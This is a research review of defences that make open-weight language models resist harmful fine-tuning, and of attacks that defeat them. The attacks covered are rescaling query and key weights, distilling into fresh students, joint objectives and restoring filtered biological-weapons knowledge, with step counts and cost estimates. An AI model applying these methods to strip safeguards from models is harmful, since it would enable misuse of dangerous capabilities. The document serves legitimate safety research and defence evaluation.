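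Research on flatness has run into the same problem. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a curvature measure that other researchers had used to certify robustness. Adding the same amount to the scores of all possible answers doesn't change a model's predictions, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Opazo fixes this by first centering the weights in a standard way, which makes the measure consistent. This would help a developer compare models, but an attacker could still train from an uncentered version.

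### The rescaled Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues ran a realistic test on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance project. The project had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Earlier work had found the filtered model harder to fine-tune for that subject. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the query and key weights and trained all the parameters on WMDP-bio questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent, three times for each version.

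| Model | Factor on query weights | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it the slowest of the four. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that filtering makes a model easier to attack.

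In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance reported for Deep Ignorance simply an artifact of parameterization. The results don't support quite so strong a claim. Rewriting the model closed 8.7 points of the original 14.7-point gap on new questions, which matter more to an attacker than questions the model has already trained on. The rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind. With only 100 new questions and three runs, the true remaining gap could be smaller or larger. The researchers also recorded accuracy only every 25 steps, so the original difference between 125 and 150 steps is a single interval.

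The comparison also uses a rewriting that speeds up the filtered model's training without trying the same one on the unfiltered model, which might speed up too. The paper's own reasoning implies comparing the fastest version of each. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a large part of a measured difference in resistance can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

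### From 280 steps to 25

The largest speed-up came from a much smaller model. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny to sort news articles into four topics, then trained it to stop distinguishing two of them, world news and business. Its accuracy on those two fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on the other two remained at 96.3%. Relearning the two topics took 252 steps on average over three seeds.

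For one of those seeds, they multiplied the query weights by 32 and divided the key weights by 32. Recovery then took 25 steps instead of 280 on the same batches of training data. Both figures are for the best of three learning rates, which was the highest one for each version. The original might have recovered sooner at an even higher rate, so the elevenfold speed-up may partly reflect the limited range of rates tested.

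This result comes from a single seed on a tiny model, so it doesn't show how much faster an attack on a large language model would become. Another small experiment found a weaker effect. Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn a set of arbitrary associations, depending on which of six scales the researchers used.

### What the rewriting has not been tried on

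Nobody appears to have published a test of reparameterization against SEAM, CTRAP or SDD. The February paper lists SEAM and a method by Yi and colleagues, apparently CTRAP, among the defences it left out. Rosati and colleagues explain that the designers had released no models to test and that their papers appeared too late. They add that fine-tuning defeated the methods in those papers' own results, though for SEAM the defeats were few and mostly slight. The October experiments also include none of the three.

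Rewriting would probably affect the three designs to different degrees. CTRAP trains the model to collapse after one step of plain gradient descent from the released parameters. From a rewritten version, that step leads to a different point, θ − αP∇L_h(θ), where the model was not trained to collapse. SEAM depends on the angle between two gradients, which rewriting can change. SDD's argument concerns which answers become more or less probable and does not mention parameters, so rewriting does not directly contradict its premise. Rewriting could still affect whether the damage spreads from harmful requests to everything else, which is the step that SDD's theorem supports least well.

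The attacker also has to find a useful rewriting, which is harder because a language model has many attention heads and other blocks that can be scaled separately. The 2026 experiments mostly used one scaling factor for all the heads and were aimed at speed. Against a self-destructing model, the attacker needs a rewriting that preserves capability, and one chosen for speed might just bring on the collapse sooner.

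An attacker who freezes the query and key weights and trains only other parts of the model gains nothing from rescaling those two, because the gradients elsewhere stay the same. The preconditioner formula applies only to plain gradient descent. Adam largely cancels the size of each gradient, so multiplying a parameter by α divides its effective step by about α instead of α².

### Optimizers that ignore the parameterization

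A method called natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the model's predictions change, rather than its parameters. In its ideal form, with very small steps, it follows the same path whichever parameters the model is written in. If an attacker used it, neither the attacker's rewriting of the model nor the developer's choice of awkward parameters would make a difference. But a defence that withstood natural gradient in one version of the model would withstand it in every version. The October paper lists this kind of attack as an open question.

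The February paper tested several optimizers that take curvature into account. On the Llama model, three of them (Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian) diverged once SpecDef was strong enough. Sophia and AdaHessian were often better than Adam at defeating the earlier defences, so the choice of optimizer can expose a weak defence even when the attacker doesn't rewrite the model in different parameters.

Rosati and colleagues also tested natural gradient itself, but only on a toy problem of separating two spirals of points. Accuracy was 62.4% before SpecDef and 58.9% after. The model had hardly learned the task even without SpecDef, so the small drop is weak evidence. With KFAC, an approximation to natural gradient, the model had learned the task, and its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.6%. Practical versions of natural gradient add a correction called damping, which makes the training path depend on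 the parameterization again. SpecDef also inserts new trainable layers, so it does more than change coordinates.

### Slowing only harmful training

The February paper suggested a remedy for SpecDef's worst practical fault, which is that it blocks all fine-tuning. A developer might link particular kinds of data to particular singular values, so that the curvature rises only for harmful training. In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. According to the October paper, both studies provide guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack. For a weight holder, the important assumption is which rewritings of the model are allowed. A guarantee that holds only for the released parameters would leave the attacker free to rewrite the model in other parameters and start from those,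 and a guarantee that covered added layers would have to deal with the attack in Theorem 8.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) presents BECON, another defence meant to slow harmful training. BECON clearly reduced harmfulness in attacks that used only harmful examples. Harmfulness rose again when the attacker used a higher learning rate or made 20 passes through the data, and stronger protection somewhat reduced the model's general ability. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

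## Attackers who train a new model on the outputs of the protected one

An attacker who rewrites a model still trains the developer's parameters in another form. In distillation, the attacker instead trains the parameters of a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the protected model, the teacher.

### What a weight holder can copy

Ordinary training compares a language model's probabilities with the one word that came next in a text. Distillation compares them with the teacher's probabilities for every word that might have come next:

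L_distill(φ) = −Σ p_θ(w) log p_φ(w)

Here θ stands for the teacher's parameters, φ for the student's, and w runs over the possible next words. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The loss is 0.97, and its minimum is 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns which other words would have been reasonable, as well as the word in the text.

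Customers of a commercial model usually see only finished text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers with this kind of access by how many queries they can make, how many different prompts they have, and what the provider's interface accepts and returns. An attacker who has the model's weights can record every output probability and run the model as often as the available computers allow. This attacker may still be limited by the supply of useful prompts, though ordinary text is plentiful.

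### Why the student might escape the trap

The argument has three steps.

1. The trap is a property of the parameters around the release point. SEAM sets the angle between two gradients there, and CTRAP trains the model to collapse after one step from there.
2. Distillation copies outputs. The teacher's parameters enter the loss only through the probabilities p_θ, so two teachers that give the same probabilities produce the same student, even if only one of them has a trap. (The two versions of the two-parameter example were such a pair.)
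3. The student has its own parameters, which can start at random values and need not even have the same arrangement of layers. Nothing in the distillation loss sets its harmful and capability gradients against each other.

There is no evident reason for a student model trained on a self-destructing model's outputs to inherit the self-destruct trap. But this is an inference, because no one appears to have published an experiment in which a self-destructing model was distilled and the student then attacked.

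Researchers tend to exclude this attacker from consideration. In their February 2026 paper on spectral deformation, Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone with the budget to distill the model or train one from scratch. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. They think no defence can withstand an attacker who can pay for distillation, because it needs only outputs, which a useful model has to provide.

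### Same outputs, different response to training

The best support for the argument comes from research on defence. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove abilities from a model so thoroughly that further training would not quickly bring them back.

They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the outputs of the English-only model on both languages, until the two almost completely agreed. A third model, starting from random parameters, learned to match the same outputs. They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the model that started from random parameters learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and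 division in place of Korean, gave the same pattern.

The three models had nearly identical outputs, but one responded differently to training because of something in its parameters. Distillation into new parameters did not transfer this property. A trap is also a hidden response to training, so distillation might not transfer it either. However, the hidden property in these experiments was a readiness to relearn, and a tendency to collapse might behave differently.

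The student's starting point mattered a great deal. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, which damages the parameters of the suppressed model and then repairs the model by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. For Korean, resistance to relearning and the computation needed for the repair both rose roughly in proportion to α. For arithmetic, the method made a meaningful difference only when α was about 0.55 or higher. An attacker who saved money by starting the student from a lightly damaged copy of a self-destructing model might therefore leave part of the trap in place.

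### Traps that show in the outputs

The argument is weaker for defences that work partly through what the model says. Chen and colleagues expect an attack on SDD to damage the model because it gives irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so the same would apply to a student that copied those answers. Token Buncher, the defence against reinforcement learning, also changes the model's probabilities on harmful requests. In both cases the student learns only from the outputs it is trained on, so the outcome depends on whether the attacker's prompts include harmful requests.

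Part of SEAM's loss makes harmful answers very unlikely, and a student that copied those low probabilities might also be somewhat fragile. But Wang and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time and found that the collapse depends mainly on the opposed gradients. The outputs give the student no direct information about those gradients.

A developer can also deliberately build a trap into a model's outputs. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers trained to work on one kind of image and give misleading answers on another. Attackers who lack the original images can train a generator to invent inputs on which the protected model (the teacher) and their copy (the student) disagree. With these classifiers as teachers, the generator drifted towards images of the second kind, so the students learned the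 misleading answers and did worse on the first kind.

Hong and colleagues then weakened the trap by filtering the generated images. The filter relied on their observation that small changes to an image easily altered the teacher's useful answers but rarely its misleading ones. Someone distilling a language model needs a generator less, because real text is easy to find. A trap in the outputs can also mislead ordinary users, unless it is confined to inputs they never supply.

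### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait to a student trained on its outputs, even when nobody can see the trait in those outputs. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes every reply that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining replies may then name the cat as its favourite animal. Perhaps a trap in a protected model could also pass to an attacker's model through ordinary text.

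According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the original study found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, so both started from the same trained parameters. An attacker might therefore try to avoid the effect by starting the student from different parameters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting parameters, including models of different sizes and architectures. In one group of tests, it occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the underlying signal weaker between different models than within one. Using different starting parameters therefore seems to help the attacker, but something hidden may still transfer to the student.

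Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. One of their students named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA correction and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which is how an attacker would have to train a student from random parameters.

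A prompt can bring out all of these traits. This includes backdoors, which *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* lists among the things that can pass between models, because a trigger sets them off. A trap takes effect only when someone trains the model, and none of these studies looked for such a trait. A direct test would be to distill a SEAM model, fine-tune the student on harmful data and see whether it collapses.

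### Refusals and missing knowledge

A student that escapes the trap may still refuse dangerous requests, because it learned from a teacher that refuses them. *Imprinting* (2026) found that students can pick up a teacher's attitude to harm while learning an ordinary task. With teachers based on Qwen3-32B, all three students of the harm-avoiding version became more harm-avoiding. The effect was weaker with teachers from another model family.

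Refusals can also weaken during distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), student models that already refused harmful requests complied with more of them after distillation on harmless tasks. Whether or not the refusals weaken, the attacker gets an ordinary trainable model, and fine-tuning it to remove them takes little compute.

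Missing knowledge is a bigger problem for the attacker. The experiments by Lee and colleagues support the claim that a trap does not carry over to the new model, but they also suggest that suppressed abilities do not either. One of their suppression methods reverses the sign of the loss on unwanted examples, much as SEAM does with harmful answers. Students distilled from the resulting models relearned the suppressed ability far more slowly than those models did. An attacker who distilled a SEAM model might therefore lose some of the knowledge that made the model worth attacking.

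How much the student would lose depends on what the teacher reveals in its other answers. The suppressed models revealed little about Korean in any context, so their students could not learn it from them. A model that refuses to help with a poison may still answer thousands of ordinary chemistry questions, and a student can learn chemistry from those answers. Distillation would probably preserve general skills best and lose most of the specialized knowledge that appears only in answers the teacher refuses to give, so the attacker would have to get that knowledge from another source.

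### Models meant to resist distillation

Companies that sell access to their models have their own reasons to prevent distillation, and researchers have proposed many defences, most of which change what the customer receives. For example, antidistillation sampling makes the teacher favour words that a student should learn badly from. Libon and colleagues report that it reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% but also reduced the teacher's by 20%. They found that deleting repetitive passages from the collected answers restored a significant part of the student's lost accuracy.

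Further training can also remove the damage. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a small model from teachers that used this defence at different strengths, then trained it further with rewards for correct answers. When the defence reduced the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the student almost caught up with one distilled from an undefended teacher. The damage lasted only when the defence was strong enough to reduce the teacher's performance by 86%.

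*DistillGuard* (2026) compared several types of defence that act on outputs and found that none protected comprehensively. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a newer design that changes the style of the protected model's reasoning. The effect persisted after an older program paraphrased the text.

Few of these results matter for an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker runs the original model and never receives the altered answers. A defence would have to be part of the weights. Libon and colleagues mention one approach that fine-tunes the teacher, which a developer could include in an open release. The fine-tuning would still have to make the outputs less useful for training student models without making them worse for everyone else.

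### What distillation costs

Sakamoto and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Their method, DLR-Lock, makes a model harder to fine-tune for any purpose but doesn't make it self-destruct. It replaces certain blocks in every layer with long chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same function. Running the chains takes fairly little computation, but training through them takes much more memory and time. For Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, fine-tuning the locked version took at least 6.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning the original to the same quality.

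They then attacked their own defence by distilling the chains back into ordinary blocks. None of the lock's mechanisms hindered this attack, because the attacker only had to run the locked model. The obstacle was the amount of training:

| Task | Arithmetic operations | Multiple of one fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the original model | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Lock the model | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 42 |
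| Distill it back into an ordinary model | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 50 |
| Train a comparable model from scratch | About 4 × 10¹⁹ | About 250 |

The last row assumes the amount of data that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. The distilled model was still improving when the experiment ended, so a full recovery would take more computation than the table shows. Sakamoto and colleagues also let the attacker use the same text they had used to lock the model. With other web text and four times the computation, the recovered model's perplexity was 15.7 or 16.1, depending on the text, compared with 15.2 for the matching text. This increase of 3 to 6% may not bother an attacker much.

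They conclude that someone with a single task has no reason to distill, since fine-tuning the locked model directly is cheaper. That reasoning doesn't apply to a self-destructing model, where direct fine-tuning is supposed to produce a useless result however much the attacker spends. The cost of distillation also matters less if one group pays for it and publishes the student model, which everyone else can then fine-tune like any ordinary model.

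However, the attacker in this experiment copied the rest of the locked model's weights, which the lock had not changed. SEAM can change any parameter, so copying some of them might also copy part of the trap. The attacker's safest option is to start with a completely new student, which takes more training.

Training a new model with 7 billion parameters, the size used in most of SEAM's tests, on the outputs of a teacher of the same size would cost roughly $16,000. The usual rule for efficient training is about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. Each token takes about six operations per parameter to train the student and two more to run the teacher, for a total of 7.8 × 10²¹ operations. A graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 5,400 hours, priced here at $3 an hour. By the same rule, a model ten times as large would cost a hundred times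 as much.

The student would probably be worse than its teacher, because developers often train small models on far more data than this rule suggests. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied students and teachers with up to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that when a teacher already exists, as it does for the attacker, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only up to a level of computation that rises with the size of the student. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the student lacks the capacity to imitate it, which limits how much money an attacker can save by copying a large model into a small one.

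Two other experiments show roughly how much quality distillation loses. DLR-Lock is itself a distillation of the original model, and it lowered the average score on seven tests from 52.1% to 49.2%. When Lee and colleagues applied their damage-and-repair method to Google's Gemma 2 2B, the score on MMLU, the broad four-choice test, fell by 4.88%. They distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used, and they expect a developer with more data and computing power to lose less. Both experiments kept much of the original model, so a student trained from random parameters on a small budget would probably lose more.

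### When another open model is cheaper

An attacker doesn't have to use the protected model. *SOPHON* (2024), an early defence against fine-tuning for particular tasks, acknowledged that an attacker can train a new model from scratch if the protected one gives worse results. Fine-tuning another open model takes even fewer resources. If that model is about as good as the protected one and has no trap, the attacker avoids distillation, which took as many resources as about 50 fine-tuning runs in the DLR-Lock experiment.

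Distillation therefore makes sense only if the protected model is clearly better than every unprotected one and the copy keeps enough of that advantage. Suppose the protected model scores 80 on the attacker's task, the best unprotected model scores 74 and a distilled student would score 76. Distillation would gain the attacker only 2 of the 6 points between the protected and unprotected models. If the student scored 73, distillation would waste money because the unprotected model would be better.

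The attacker can also combine the two by using the other open model as the student. That model can already write and reason, so it has to learn only what the protected model does better. Javaheri and colleagues did something similar when they distilled the mathematical reasoning of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters into a Llama model with 3 billion. In their main comparison, distillation followed by training with rewards gave better results than either method alone. Starting from an open model should cost far less than starting from random parameters, and the student's parameters still don't come from the protected model. It also makes distillation practical for attackers who can't afford to train a model from scratch, a group that the usual assumption about the attacker's budget leaves out.

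## Whether one method could defeat every self-destructing model

The statement that some attack defeats every self-destructing model can mean two things. With D for a defence and A for an attack, they are:

for every D, there is an A that defeats D
there is an A that defeats every D

Each self-destructing model could be vulnerable to some attack, even if no single attack defeats them all.

An attacker with unlimited resources can throw away the released parameters and train a new model, so the claim that every defence has some attack is trivially true. The claim is only interesting for attacks that take fewer resources than training a new model.

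A weight holder can approximate a master attack by combining many attacks. A failed attack leaves the original file intact, so someone who has a different attack for each of ten defences can run all ten on separate copies and keep the best result. This combined procedure defeats all ten defences and takes as much work as the ten attacks together, but it may fail against an eleventh. The 2005 attack on self-checking code didn't have this limit because it changed how the operating system translated addresses, which no checksumming scheme controlled. It therefore also worked against schemes that nobody had designed yet.

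### What a master attack would have to change

The equivalent for models would be something that every self-destructing model depends on and no developer controls. An attacker who holds the weights can change the training objective, but this does not make the trap irrelevant. Training for harm and capability together still follows the harmful gradient, and SEAM's opposed gradients still slow the attacker down. Training for longer does not avoid the trap either, because it starts inside the region that the developer shaped. Reparameterizing a model changes how it responds to training, but which reparameterization helps depends on that model's gradients, so the attacker may have to search again for each model.

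Distillation is the closest equivalent to the checksum attack, because it needs only the outputs that every useful model has to provide. But it requires far more than the six instructions that the attack added on the UltraSparc, and the student model may not learn information that the teacher model's refusals keep out of its outputs.

### How the two assumptions differ

Under the split-memory attack, each guard computed exactly the right checksum and the altered program ran at practically full speed. Attacks on models vary in how harmful they make the model, how much of its ability remains and how much computing time they take. Attackers also differ in what they will accept. Any claim that one method defeats every self-destructing model therefore has to set the acceptable losses and computing time beforehand, because a method that defeats every defence by a loose standard might defeat none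 by a strict one.

A second difference, which favours the attacker of a model, is that stored parameters cannot test which optimizer is about to change them, whereas a running program can test its environment, as Giffin and colleagues' self-modifying code did. Henderson and colleagues suggested that future designs might conceal self-destruct triggers in a network's architecture, but they did not build such a design. Anyone who holds the weights can also inspect the architecture, since they need it to run the model.

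The third difference favours the developer. A purchased program must contain the functions the buyer paid for, so an attacker who disables the copy protection gets all of them. A model's developer doesn't have to include everything an attacker wants. An attacker who gets past every trap still has only what the model learned, which may not include how to culture a dangerous virus.

### Which attacks researchers have tried

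The table shows how four defences have fared against four kinds of attack. Like the others, spectral deformation makes a model collapse under training, but it blocks fine-tuning for any purpose, while the others are selective.

| Defence | Longer training | Joint objective | Reparameterization | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Tested: held in its designers' attacks | Tested: held in its designers' attacks | Untested | Untested |
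| CTRAP | Tested: harmfulness rose in every run | Tested: harmfulness rose and ability survived | Untested | Untested |
| SDD | Tested: harmfulness rose in every run | Tested: harmfulness rose and ability survived | Untested | Untested |
| Spectral deformation | Untested | Untested | Proved and tested: attacker can undo it by enlarging the model | Untested |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. Zloczower and colleagues left the joint-objective tests of CTRAP and SDD out of the later version of their paper. Only SEAM's own designers have published attacks on SEAM.

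Longer training is also listed as "untested" against spectral deformation. At high settings the model diverged within about ten steps, so a longer run at the same learning rate would have achieved nothing. An attacker could try a much lower rate for much longer, but Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning at rates below 0.000001. They chose the strength of the deformation with this limit in mind.

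No attack in the table beat all four defences, but a master attack could still exist because nine of the sixteen combinations are untested, including all four for distillation. Casper and colleagues list distillation, pruning (deleting some parameters), quantization (storing parameters less precisely) and merging (combining parameters with another model's) among the threats that researchers had not yet studied adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. Developers of the largest models test even less. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

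### Whether an attacker can always unlock a capability

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that as long as a released model still contains a harmful capability, an adaptive attacker can get past any defence that only blocks access to it. The attacker would not need to know how the defence works, only how to search for a nearby model that keeps the original's general ability and shows the suppressed behaviour again. This would explain why so many defences fail.

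They argue that every defence they surveyed works only locally, and that none comes with a proof that harmful and capable models are out of reach elsewhere. This describes the defences fairly, but it doesn't show that an attacker could find such a model with reasonable effort, even if no barrier exists.

The experiments fill only part of the gap. Besides the joint objective, Zloczower and colleagues tried an attack that keeps the harmful objective but starts with a very high learning rate, to move the parameters away from the trap, and then lowers it. They tested this attack only on SDD, where the share of harmful responses rose by 63.9 to 70.9 percentage points on three models, while average capability fell by 1.0 to 7.6 points. But SDD had already failed against a small, ordinary attack in the same paper, so this result is weak evidence that the high initial rate defeated it. They extend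 their conclusion to SEAM by argument alone.

The word "merely" also makes the conjecture hard to test, because one can decide whether a defence locked a capability or removed it after seeing whether any attack succeeds. A fair test requires some way to measure, before any attack, whether the capability is still there. Mutual information is a natural candidate, but Rosati and colleagues constructed a model that had no mutual information about the harmful task and still recovered in one step. By that measure, removing a capability would not be enough to keep it from coming back.

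The conjecture also can't hold for every conceivable lock. A strongly encrypted file contains its text, yet nobody can read it without the key. Encryption works because a nearly correct key produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong one does, so an attacker can't tell from a guess whether they are getting close. An attacker training a model does get such hints, since the loss usually falls a little as the model improves.

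In principle, a developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to encrypt inputs for it, as Casper and colleagues describe. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Users would also depend on the developer for every question they asked, which would remove most of what makes an open-weight model useful. For models that anyone can run and train freely, the conjecture remains plausible but unproved.

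### When raising the cost is enough

A defence can be worth having even if some attack beats it. Henderson and colleagues set out to make an adversary prefer starting from scratch, and they define how much computation a released model saves someone who wants to reach a level of performance p on a harmful task:

saving(p) = C(random parameters, p) − C(released parameters, p)

C is the cost of searching through a set of training methods until one reaches p. Suppose this search costs $50,000 from random parameters and $2,000 from an ordinary open-weight model, a saving of $48,000. A defence that raises the $2,000 to $30,000 cuts the saving to $20,000. The protected model is still the cheaper starting point, and an attacker with $30,000 could still afford the attack, but the defence would stop someone with only $10,000.

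Henderson and colleagues measured how much data an attacker needed and left the amount of computation to later work. Most researchers since then have counted training steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder attackers.

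They also found a large gap between designers' results and those of other researchers. Designers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. The survey, from October 2025, predates spectral deformation and the 2026 attacks. As with distillation, one successful attacker could publish the result for everyone else.

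Still, the attacks have not succeeded everywhere. When Zloczower and colleagues used the joint objective on the Qwen3-8B model protected by VAA, the harmful share rose by an average of 23.9 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5. A spread that large means the share rose by less than 8 points in at least one run. The same recipe can therefore succeed or nearly fail on one model by chance, whereas a master attack should work reliably. But an attacker can rerun a failed attempt, so this variation protects a model only if each attempt takes substantial resources.

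Developers can also make their simulated attackers more varied. Casper and colleagues observe that existing defences each train against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against a wider range might give protection that generalizes better. MLAC, the first self-destructing design, already draws a training method at each step from a set that stands in for the real attacker's options, but Henderson and colleagues filled the set only with variants of ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could add joint objectives, long runs and rewritten versions of the model. PATCHER's success with longer simulations suggests that some of these additions would help, at least when the attacker's data resemble the developer's.

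However, each addition increases the compute needed for training, and varied simulations do little to prevent distillation, because a student model learns only from outputs that ordinary users also receive.

Henderson and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other, and warned developers against overconfidence. Casper and colleagues raised the possibility that methods applied after the main training cannot deeply remove some kinds of knowledge, in which case developers would have to intervene earlier.

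### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker cannot extract it, whichever objective, optimizer or set of parameters they choose for training. Distilling the model doesn't help either, because the teacher model lacks the knowledge. Of the designs considered here, removing the knowledge from the training data therefore depends least on assumptions about how an attacker will train. The main assumption is that the attacker can't easily supply the missing knowledge.

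O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They filtered the text that a language model learns from in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms such as "pathogen" from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Any text with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. This cleared about 92% of the documents.
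2. A small classifier read the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list had flagged, 8.42% of the main training text. The removed documents certainly included a lot of harmless biology, but O'Brien and colleagues wanted to miss as little dangerous material as possible.

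They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and another in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

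In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, but it did not affect the filtered models' scores.

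These results also weaken Zloczower and colleagues' claim that truly removing a capability is prohibitive at present because it makes the model less useful. For this subject and at this scale, filtering took little compute and did little measurable damage, although a developer can't apply it to a model that already exists.

### Putting the knowledge back

The simplest way to supply missing knowledge is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

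How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. But experts are better than novices at finding and interpreting papers, and a model with knowledge of the subject may likewise do better than one without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

An attacker can also restore the knowledge by training, and computing power is not much of an obstacle. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, or roughly $100 at the $3 an hour used earlier for distillation. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more, and expect good data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP collection of texts and tests cost over $200,000 to make and is deliberately fairly harmless. A dangerous collection would require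 rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the need for good data would stop anyone, and that obstacle would disappear if somebody published a dangerous collection.

The type of data matters as well as the amount. In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues trained the strictly filtered model on WMDP-Bio questions instead of scientific papers. At the highest learning rate they tried, it went from 40.8% to above 60% in about 126 steps. At a third of that rate it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. Part of the faster gain may be skill at answering this sort of question, since the test rewards tricks, and an attacker who lacks the knowledge would need someone else to write the answers. But 126 steps is a long way from 10,000, and the result shows how much a figure for resistance depends on the attack behind it. (As the later rescaling experiment found, it also depends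 on how the developer happened to scale the weights.)

A model may also be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from what it still knows. Rosati and colleagues point out in their October 2026 paper that leaving out a set of documents makes a model independent of those documents but not of everything they contain, because harmless text can teach much of the same material. In their news-topic experiment, a model that had never been trained to tell world news from business learned to do so in about 75 steps, compared with 252 for the model that had unlearned the distinction. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models also differed in how well they handled the other topics, and telling news topics apart is far easier than laboratory biology. But leaving a task out of training gives little protection when a model's general knowledge already covers most of it.

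O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the filtered models more ignorant by adding false information. They had another model rewrite the biology texts with errors and mixed these versions into the last phase of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false texts how to guess at biology questions.

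Filtering training data seems to work for precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it has not worked reliably for tendencies such as abusive language or willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without any special knowledge. Even for biology, results depend on the details of the filtering, and one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. Computer security may be the hardest case, because breaking into a system and defending it require largely the same knowledge.
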